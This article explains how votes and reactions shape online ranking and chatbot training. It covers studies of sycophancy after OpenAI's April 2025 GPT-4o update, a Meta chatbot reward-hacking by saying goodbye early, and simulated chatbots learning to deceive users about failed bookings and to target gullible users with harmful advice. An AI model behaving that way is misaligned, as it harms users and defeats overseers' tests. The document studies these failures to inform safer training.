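When most posts get mostly upvotes, a downvote counts for more than an upvote on sites that rank posts by their share of upvotes. Suppose a post has 95 upvotes and 5 downvotes, and ten people agree to vote it down. Its share falls from 95% to 86%, and it needs 190 more upvotes to recover. McMillen says downvotes count for more however a site calculates scores, but if the site ranks by upvotes minus downvotes, ten more upvotes are enough. Even then, early downvotes can hide a new post, as may have happened on Reddit.

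McMillen also objects that a downvote can mean several things: that a post is offensive, a duplicate, off-topic or just disliked by the voter. Moderators should handle offensive posts, and software can link a duplicate to the original. People who merely dislike a post can ignore it, and the site can rank posts by their upvotes from the past day.

McMillen believes that newcomers whose first post attracts many downvotes will probably not return. Cheng and colleagues found that authors who received bad votes were more likely to stay than those who received good ones. But the matched CNN authors had written about 600 earlier comments on average, so the finding is weak evidence about newcomers.

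The main argument for keeping downvotes is that they provide information upvotes cannot. In the earlier example of a divisive post and an agreeable one, likes alone could not show how many viewers disliked the divisive post. Downvotes also let readers push down a bad post that reached the top through early luck.

A site could keep the information that downvotes provide without showing them to authors, as the commenting service that Cheng and colleagues studied later did. Hiding downvotes might prevent some of the reactions the researchers observed, although authors could still notice that fewer people were replying. This change would not stop an organised group from burying a post, because the hidden votes would still lower its rank.

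## What chatbots learn from thumbs and reactions

Votes can influence what authors write, and a company that trains a chatbot on votes uses this kind of influence on purpose. Training makes the chatbot produce more of the replies that a reward model scores highly, so even a weak preference among voters can greatly change the chatbot's behavior.

Companies usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If training continues until the reward and the penalty balance, the relative frequency of two replies to the same prompt, A and B, becomes

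$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π₀ is how often the chatbot gave a particular reply before this training, π is how often it gives that reply afterwards, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies flatter the user. The company scores each reply with a weighted average of its main reward (weight 1 − w) and a reward learned from thumbs (weight w). A flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main reward and 0.6 higher on the thumbs reward, so its combined score is higher by 0.8w − 0.2. The table shows the result when β is 0.02.

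| Weight on thumbs (w) | Flattering reply's advantage | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | Almost none |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.3 | +0.04 | 45% |
| 0.4 | +0.12 | 98% |

Doubling the weight on thumbs ratings from 0.2 to 0.4 makes flattery nearly universal, even though users' tastes stay the same. Real training may stop well before flattery becomes this common, but it pushes in the same direction. Flattery is a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them.

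### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

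Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had influenced ChatGPT before this update. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lists them among the signals the company uses to teach models how to behave, and says that in this update it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. The new reward from thumbs was one of several changes, including the use of fresher data and the model's memory of earlier chats. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought thumbs had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

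This explanation resembles the example above, in which a little more weight on thumbs is enough to favor flattery. But neither statement gives the weight placed on thumbs or describes how the model would have behaved without them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. These included an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs, along with side-by-side comparisons and how much people use the product. Because it had also trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings, checking the result with thumbs could not reveal flattery that users enjoyed.

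OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

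### How people rate sycophantic answers

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users rate agreement more highly than criticism. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested this in two experiments about personal conflicts. The version published in *Science* (Cheng et al., 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 American participants.

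In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, and in each case readers there had judged that the person was. In one of these experiments, the researchers also told some participants that a human had written the reply.

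In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

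| Question | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good was the response? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would you use this source again? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Were you in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Will you try to repair the relationship? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and placed more trust in the chatbot that wrote them. When people discussed their own conflicts, the difference in quality ratings was only about a third of a standard deviation, judging by its margin of error, so many of them must have rated the critical chatbot highly. But as the earlier formula shows, training can make a chatbot consistently sycophantic even when the average preference for sycophancy is modest.

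Unlike ordinary votes, these ratings do not depend on who chose to vote, because every participant had to answer. Both groups described the chatbot as objective or fair about equally often, which suggests that many people did not recognise sycophancy. People rated a reply more highly when they thought a human had written it, but a sycophantic reply changed their judgement of the conflict by about the same amount whether they thought a human or a chatbot had written it.

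The main limitation is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. The researchers compared a chatbot that approved of everything a person had done with one that condemned it, and people might like a balanced reply as much as a sycophantic one. They left out a neutral version partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. They also did not establish who was at fault in participants' own conflicts, or ask participants weeks later whether they were still glad of the advice. The experiments therefore show what people prefer at the time more clearly than what they would approve of on reflection.

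Anthropic used its own model to search conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for ones in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, push aside the user's values or lead the user to act against them. For example, Claude might confirm without question that a user's partner is manipulative, or write a confrontational message for the user to send. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

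The share of favourable ratings fell below average when a user seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted a value judgement that was not really their own. Some users said they regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. But the share was above average when users seemed to have acted on false beliefs. Asking people to vote later might therefore catch advice they regret but would not catch errors they still believe.

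The conversations before and after people acted came from different users, so the fall does not show individuals changing their minds. Anthropic also warns that people who use the thumbs may not be typical users. Still, the results agree with the experiments, and they come from votes people cast in ordinary use.

Paid or expert judgement does not automatically solve the problem. *Who's in Charge?*, the paper behind Anthropic's article, also tested a preference model, a reward model that learns from comparisons between pairs of replies. Although the model's developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave higher scores to replies that were more likely to undermine a user's judgement.

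Myra Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy was common in the 11 models they tested. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The forum's verdict on each post came from the top comment, so it also depended on votes, but the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgements.

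The tests ran from March to August 2025 on models ranging from GPT-5 to older ones such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the 51% may not describe current chatbots. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was declining across generations of its models but had not disappeared. It gave no figures for the decline. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's judgement rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic could not tell whether the rise was due to its models, its users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate.

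### Training a chatbot to win hearts

Han and colleagues isolated the effect of votes more clearly than OpenAI's update did. They trained versions of a Meta chatbot that differed only in how much weight Love reactions had, and compared them on real users.

The researchers first looked for a vote worth predicting. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies that got a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjusting for how many messages they had sent. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. If 30% of users normally return, 8% higher odds means about 31.6% would. The link between hearts and returning does not show that getting more hearts would bring people back, since users who already like a product may both react more and return more.

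They then trained the reward model. Because only about 0.1% of messages had a Love reaction, they raised that share to 10% in the training data. In a test on later conversations, the model scored a reply with a Love reaction higher than one without about 85% of the time.

The reward model was also good at predicting how whole chatbots would do. The researchers used it to score the replies of ten earlier chatbot versions to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with changes in Love reactions in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, and although ten versions is a small sample, the true correlation is probably above 0.8. A company could therefore use the model to predict whether an update would get more or fewer Love reactions before any user saw it.

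Another experiment tested whether single votes are good enough for training. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, but users normally vote on one reply at a time. The researchers took a public set of comparisons, kept one reply from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between replies than one trained on the full comparisons, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But the labels came from people a company had asked to judge every pair, so the experiment did not measure the bias that arises when users choose what to rate.

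In the last stage, the chatbot repeatedly wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. It was trained on separate sets of prompts for helpfulness, safety and Love. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The table's first and last rows come from these live tests and the researchers' analysis of the replies, and the middle two come from separate tests.

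| Measure | No weight on Love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. The interval for the second is 19% to 37%. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

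Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. Differences between scores mean more. The helpfulness model uses the standard Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The fall from 1.53 to 1.28 means a judge would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time. For the smaller fall, to 1.46, the figure is about 52%. The loss was therefore moderate, and some of it may have occurred because a smaller share of the training was devoted to helpfulness.

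### Why goodbyes scored well

The chatbot's growing habit of saying goodbye is an example of reward hacking, in which a trained system raises its score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after each message. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

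The chatbot's habit of saying goodbye too early came from the way people used the heart reaction. They often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, as a friendly way to finish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, but the user may have been grateful for the conversation that came before the farewell. A chatbot that says goodbye too early leaves out the help that made the user grateful.

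Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. Their share of replies rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. If the extra goodbyes had received hearts at the same rate as ordinary ones, they would have raised the total by only two or three percent, compared with the 28% the researchers observed. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone, though the goodbyes were the easiest part of the change to recognise as a mistake.

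A company that tracked only Love reactions would have concluded that the training had worked as planned. The reward model's average score rose by 18% with the smaller weight and 33% with the larger, and both increases were within the margin of error of the live results.

Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, although people often gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. They concluded that the model was likely to be useful only for improving tone and style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals. The researchers tried to remove the misleading examples with a safety filter, but this helped very little, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

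They suggest rewarding Love only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. A farewell would then earn a reward if the user seemed ready to leave, but not in answer to a greeting. They did not test this and instead limited the weight on Love, since the version with a weight of 0.1 did not repeatedly say goodbye.

### Four biases in votes on AI characters

Another Meta team drew a more cautious conclusion in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue the chat within ten minutes, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or send written feedback.

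The predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up were the most reliable. In a small study, they largely agreed with a preference model the team had trained on annotators' choices between pairs of replies. But the team judged them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

Two of the reasons concern timing. People seldom rate clarifying questions, and they tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when compliments are common. The team connects the second habit with ChatGPT's sycophancy, and the same pattern rewarded goodbyes in the Love study.

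The third reason is that the share of positive votes differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose the two uses are equally common among rated replies, and 90% of votes on role-play are positive, compared with 60% on images. A model that scored replies only by their use would still rank a liked reply above a disliked one about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. It would look fairly accurate without learning anything about what makes a good picture or a good line of dialogue. Adjusting the votes for each use could reduce this problem, but only if the team knew how voting habits differed between uses.

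Finally, the reward model relied too heavily on earlier parts of the conversation. If a user was already delighted, even a mediocre reply was likely to get a thumbs-up. The model could predict that vote from the user's mood, but this would not help it choose between possible replies. In the earlier formula's terms, it could correctly predict that r(A) and r(B) were both high and still rank them in the wrong order.

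The team therefore used the two most reliable predictions only to help select training examples. For each prompt, a model wrote several replies, and the predicted scores helped decide which one the chatbot would learn to imitate. The chatbot could pick up biases from these choices, but it had less opportunity to exploit them because the choices were limited to replies that existing models had already written. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot keeps changing and being scored on new replies, so it can gradually discover odd ones that the reward model overrates.

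Choosing the best replies does not guarantee good results on its own. The Love study also chose the best of four replies, but it repeated this for about 10,000 steps as the chatbot changed. The characters' team rebuilt its selected examples once for each new version and used the preference model as the main score.

### The failure of version 12

The team's decision also followed the failure of version 12 of the characters, although votes were not the main cause. The company measured success by engagement, meaning how regularly people used the characters and how much active users did. In week-long live tests, version 11 had increased regular use by 4.5% and the activity of active users by 18.2%. Version 12 increased regular use by only 0.05% and reduced the activity of active users by 2.9%.

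The preference model had predicted that version 12 would do very well. On conversations from users, it rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. On internal conversations, it rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. The team concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards unusual replies that the preference model could not score reliably. Replies with emojis had also become much more common in versions 11 and 12.

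This failure shows that any learned score can become misleading if training optimises for it too hard. It is not evidence that thumbs are worse than expert judgement, because the preference model had learned mainly from trained annotators. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. Later versions stayed within this limit and again did well in live tests.

Some bad habits come from the conversations a chatbot practises on rather than from the score. In another experiment, the researchers removed every emoji from a reply before the reward model saw it, so the model could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in its practice conversations. Cleaning up the votes would not have fixed this, so the team began to edit the practice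 conversations too.

### Learning which users to manipulate

The Meta studies measured average effects on large numbers of people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation to test what happens when only a few users give votes that reward harmful behaviour. Another language model played all the users and rated each reply. The researchers then repeatedly trained the chatbot on its highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations, using a method that learns from single votes.

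They built four kinds of conversation in which a bad reply could earn a good vote.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error they could not see | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice about trying something harmful | Having done it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
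| Politics | Strong agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The chatbot started from a model with safety training that behaved well in most of these conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared after a few rounds, and also appeared with larger models from another family. When the researchers asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but such justifications would make the behaviour harder to recognise from the reasoning alone.

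At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way. For the therapy conversations, the researchers then reduced this to 2% of users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes in the 2% and continued to advise everyone else properly.

A simple calculation explains why the other 98% did not prevent this. Let p be the share of susceptible users, g the extra reward that a harmful reply earns from them, and l the reward it loses with everyone else. A chatbot that treats all users alike gains from harmful replies only if

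$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l$$

When p is 2%, g would have to be more than 49 times as large as l. But a chatbot that can recognise susceptible users loses nothing with the others. Its average vote rises by p × g, which is positive however small p is, even though the chatbot is harming some of its users.

This risk is greater with users' votes than with paid annotators' votes. An annotator usually judges someone else's conversation, so the chatbot has no information about the annotator, whereas a user's own messages can reveal a good deal about what that user will reward. Training on users' votes is attractive partly because it lets a chatbot adapt to each person, but this ability also makes the targeting possible.

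The simulation does not show how often real people would reward such replies, because Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would reward. They acknowledge that the set-up for advice about trying something harmful was unrealistic. Their case rests on the 2% result, which requires only a small minority of users to vote this way. Users who coordinate their votes can also deliberately corrupt this kind of training.

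One of the two remedies the researchers tried was mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell very little.

The second approach was to have another language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This worked better, though none of the four versions tested was best in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn to behave badly from borderline cases that got through. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather, and the filter was less likely to catch this.

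Ordinary safety tests often missed the harmful behaviour. The trained chatbots usually did about as well as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and the one that targeted 2% of users did no worse. Adding safety examples improved the test scores even when it barely changed how the chatbot treated susceptible users. The researchers recommend examining the chatbot's replies in the kinds of conversation it was trained on, since a general test may not include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

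## What surveys, written comments and other signals add

Companies can supplement votes with other evidence about what people value and whether content is good. They can ask users direct questions, read written complaints, look for agreement between people who usually disagree, label content by a separate standard, or check what happened afterwards. All of these cost more to run than a thumbs button, and some have the same problems as votes.

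### Asking people what they expect to like

People mostly rate items they expected to like, but a site can learn about other items by asking people to predict their ratings. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they would rate films they had not seen. Chen and colleagues compared 551 of these predictions, from 277 members, with the ratings those members gave at least a day later, and typically about two months later.

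The researchers also tested MovieLens's own predictions and three recommenders they had trained on up to 33 million ratings.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Trained recommenders | 0.54 to 0.59 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 64% to 67% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

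Members were the best predictors of their own ratings. Adding a member's forecast to all the information available to the recommenders cut the average squared error by 26%, so members knew things about their tastes that past ratings had not revealed. Their lead over the trained recommenders was smaller in ranking films. Only 77 members had rated two films differently, and the lead could be due to chance.

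Members might have anchored on their forecasts and repeated them when they rated the film. To test this, the researchers found 238 cases in which a member had rated a film at least a month earlier but now reported not having seen it. The forecast correlated at 0.67 with the old rating, which it could not have influenced, although a faint memory of the film may have helped the member forecast. The recommenders did at least as well on these films, most of which were old and popular, so asking members for forecasts seems most useful when a site has little data about a film.

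Asking for forecasts does not solve the problem of low response rates. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts. Only 2.1% of the forecasts led to a rating that the researchers could use, and members were far more likely to rate a film later if they had expected to love it. Reweighting the data to represent the other forecasts gave similar results, but it could not correct for unrecorded reasons why members did or did not rate a film.

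A site also has to ask members about each film separately, because their forecasts for other films added no detectable information about the film in question. The study did not test whether asking improves recommendations.

### Satisfaction surveys

A satisfaction survey lets a platform choose which items people judge, so it can ask about videos that nobody felt strongly enough to vote on. YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, because a click did not show that someone had watched a video. But people can spend hours on videos and regret it, so YouTube also asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

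Most views have no survey answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict the missing ones. It tests the model on answers held out of the training data, but these too come only from people who chose to respond. YouTube's *Recommendations*, a page about its current system, still lists satisfaction surveys among the system's signals.

Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos how well a video matches their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), when Facebook's earlier rules identified a video as a good match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%.

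In Meta's live test with more than 10 million users, ranking with the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.8%. Meta had trained the model to predict answers to the same survey question, so these gains do not show that people were more satisfied in other ways. The company weights the answers to correct for people who don't respond, but still lists survey bias as a problem to work on.

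The results also depend on the question. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested three questions on a large social media platform, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They asked whether a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth the viewer's time, or how likely the viewer was to return for more posts like it.

Using answers to the question about returning raised accuracy from 78% to 83% when predicting whether someone would use the platform the next day. Answers to the other two questions made no significant difference. A company that wants people to come back might prefer the question about returning. But asking whether a video was worth someone's time comes closer to measuring whether they approve of it on reflection, because people can return every day to something they wish they used less. In a two-week live test, ranking with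 predicted answers to the question about returning increased visits per user by only 0.03% but also reduced complaints about content.

Surveys do not measure accuracy. YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. What people say they want can also be one-sided. For example, ranking tweets by stated preference mainly removed posts from the other political side.

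### Written complaints

A written reply can identify what was wrong with a response, as in "you forgot to label the y-axis", which a thumbs-down cannot do. Such replies are also much more common than thumbs. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled about a hundred chatbot conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They call this implicit feedback, although it is as deliberate as a thumbs-down.

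These comments are hard to find and use. When Liu and colleagues asked a language model to sort messages from whole conversations into praise, complaints and neither, it was right only 55% of the time. Praise was also a poor guide to quality, because some users praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

Researchers disagree about how useful complaints are for improving a chatbot. Liu and colleagues took requests where the user had complained about the answer and had a stronger model write a new one. They gave the stronger model the complaint in one version and only the original request in the other. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. The table shows the trained models' scores on the benchmarks MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

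| Model and source of the conversations | MT-Bench, without complaints | MT-Bench, with complaints | WildBench, without complaints | WildBench, with complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the easier benchmark but lowered all four scores on the harder one. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

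In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that users' complaints help models improve their answers but that automated judges fail to recognise the improvement. They asked a large and a small language model to revise faulty answers, with or without a user's comment. For some answers, the researchers planted an error and simulated a comment explaining how to fix it. Others came from real conversations in which the user had complained. A separate model then decided whether each revision had fixed the problem.

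| Answers and model revising them | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, small model | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

More detailed comments helped more. On a smaller set of planted errors, the small model fixed 49% without a comment, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it. A thumbs-down gives about as much information as a comment saying only that the answer was wrong.

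The researchers then had an automated judge compare the two revisions of each answer. When only the revision written with the comment had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in 34% of cases from real conversations for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge seemed to be influenced by changes in style. It did better on planted errors, at 55% and 81% respectively.

The results for real conversations are uncertain, because people often disagreed with the automated measure of whether a revision had fixed the problem. When annotators checked samples by hand, their agreement with the measure (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. Both the rise from 70% to 89% and the judge's 34% depend on this weak measure. The planted errors are better evidence, although the simulated comments were always correct,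 unlike real users' comments.

Automated judging may explain some of the disagreement, since Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score both benchmarks. But GPT-4 did detect some benefit, since it gave models trained with complaints higher scores on MT-Bench. It may have missed more of the benefit on the harder questions, or the training may have made the models worse at them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revisions and did not train a model on the comments, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

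Many complaints also apply only to the person who made them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered complaints with a language model, which classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, a chatbot should not learn to make every pasta recipe vegan.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

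When opinion is divided, a simple vote count favours the larger or more active side. Community Notes, a system on X for adding context to misleading posts, tries to correct for this. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the system infers from patterns in the ratings. The predicted rating goes up if they have the same sign and down if they have opposite signs. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's score. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method under the system's original name, describes this score as the helpfulness that viewpoint and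 leniency do not explain.

Suppose 80% of raters have a viewpoint of +1, the rest have −1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for all of them. The larger group gives note A an average rating of 1.0, and the smaller group gives it 0.1. Both groups give note B an average of 0.75. Note A has the higher overall average, 0.82 compared with 0.75, but the model attributes much of its support to viewpoint (f_n = 0.45) and gives it a score of 0.25, below note B's 0.45.

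X publishes a note if its score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. Note B's score is high enough, but only if it has enough ratings. To avoid publishing notes on thin evidence, the system pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that a note with k ratings gets a score of about

$$i_n = \bar r\,\frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

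where r̄ is the average part of its ratings that the other terms do not explain. Note B, with r̄ = 0.45, would need 72 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note with r̄ = 0.6 would need 18.

Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished Community Notes that had failed only the score test in a reconstruction of X's main model. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Of those at least six months old, 44% had received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

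The published notes seem accurate on at least one topic. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But other studies Laprevotte cites found that X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Meta, which has adopted a similar system, reported publishing 6%.

A late note does less to limit a post's spread because most people see a post soon after it appears. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that posts get about 50% fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appears after about 48 hours.

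Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of data on 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X had not, and raters from the general population found them about as helpful as the notes that only X published. But the rule would have missed about a quarter of the notes X published, and the notes published by both methods would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier under the proposed rule.

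Agreement between two sides also doesn't prove accuracy, since both may share a mistaken belief. People can disagree in more than one way, but *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X still uses a single number for each viewpoint. If that number mainly separates left from right, a note could win support from both while dividing people by religion or nationality.

Rewards for raters can weaken the independence that the method needs. In September 2022, Community Notes began to reward raters for matching a note's final status, and allowed only those with a good record to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Controversial topics also received fewer notes than other topics.

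These changes could reflect a different mix of users, especially since Twitter changed owners in October 2022. The researchers found that existing raters' viewpoints shifted more than new raters' did, which suggests that new arrivals were not the only cause. But the study had no comparison group unaffected by the reward.

### Labels for a separate standard

A site can also judge content by its own standard and show the result next to the votes. Wu and Zhao (2025) tested this in *Beyond Likes* with 496 Americans. Participants saw four real Reddit comments on a political or social topic and chose the one they would most like to post. Two were popular on Reddit but had low quality scores, and the other two were less popular but had high quality scores.

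The researchers called the quality score an expert score, but it came from the language model GPT-4o. It measured how well a comment fitted ideas from positive psychology, such as kindness and constructive participation. Each participant made four choices and saw a different combination of scores each time.

| Scores on display | Participants who chose a comment with a high quality score |
|---|---|
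| None | 67.2% |
| Popularity only | 50.9% |
| Quality only | 83.5% |
| Both | 68.5% |

Adding the quality score to the popularity score raised the share of participants choosing a high-quality comment by 17.6 percentage points. But showing no scores worked about as well as showing both. A site that wants to reduce the influence of popularity could therefore hide the popularity score instead of adding a quality score.

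The quality score alone had a strong effect, although participants did not know who the experts were or how they had reached their judgements. People may defer to an official label much as they follow a crowd, so a wrong label could mislead them too. This label did not measure accuracy, and a rude but correct comment could score badly. Participants chose comments to post rather than voting on them, so the study does not show how labels would change votes.

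Labels can also affect ranking without users seeing them. YouTube uses trained evaluators to judge whether news and information videos are reliable, with doctors and other experts advising on some subjects. A model learns from these judgements and applies them to all videos, and the company promotes reliable sources even if other videos get better survey ratings. After YouTube began demoting misleading and other borderline videos in 2019, the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%. Such labels let the ranking take quality into account, but someone has to write the guidelines, and the model can repeat the evaluators' mistakes across the whole site.

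### Outcomes that can be checked

Some evidence does not depend on what people say, such as whether a program passes a test, whether a booking is in the database, or whether a buyer returns a product. These outcomes can reveal errors that users have not noticed, which surveys and written complaints cannot do. In Kongsilp's simulations, for example, customers thanked a chatbot for changes it had never made, and only the database showed that the changes were missing.

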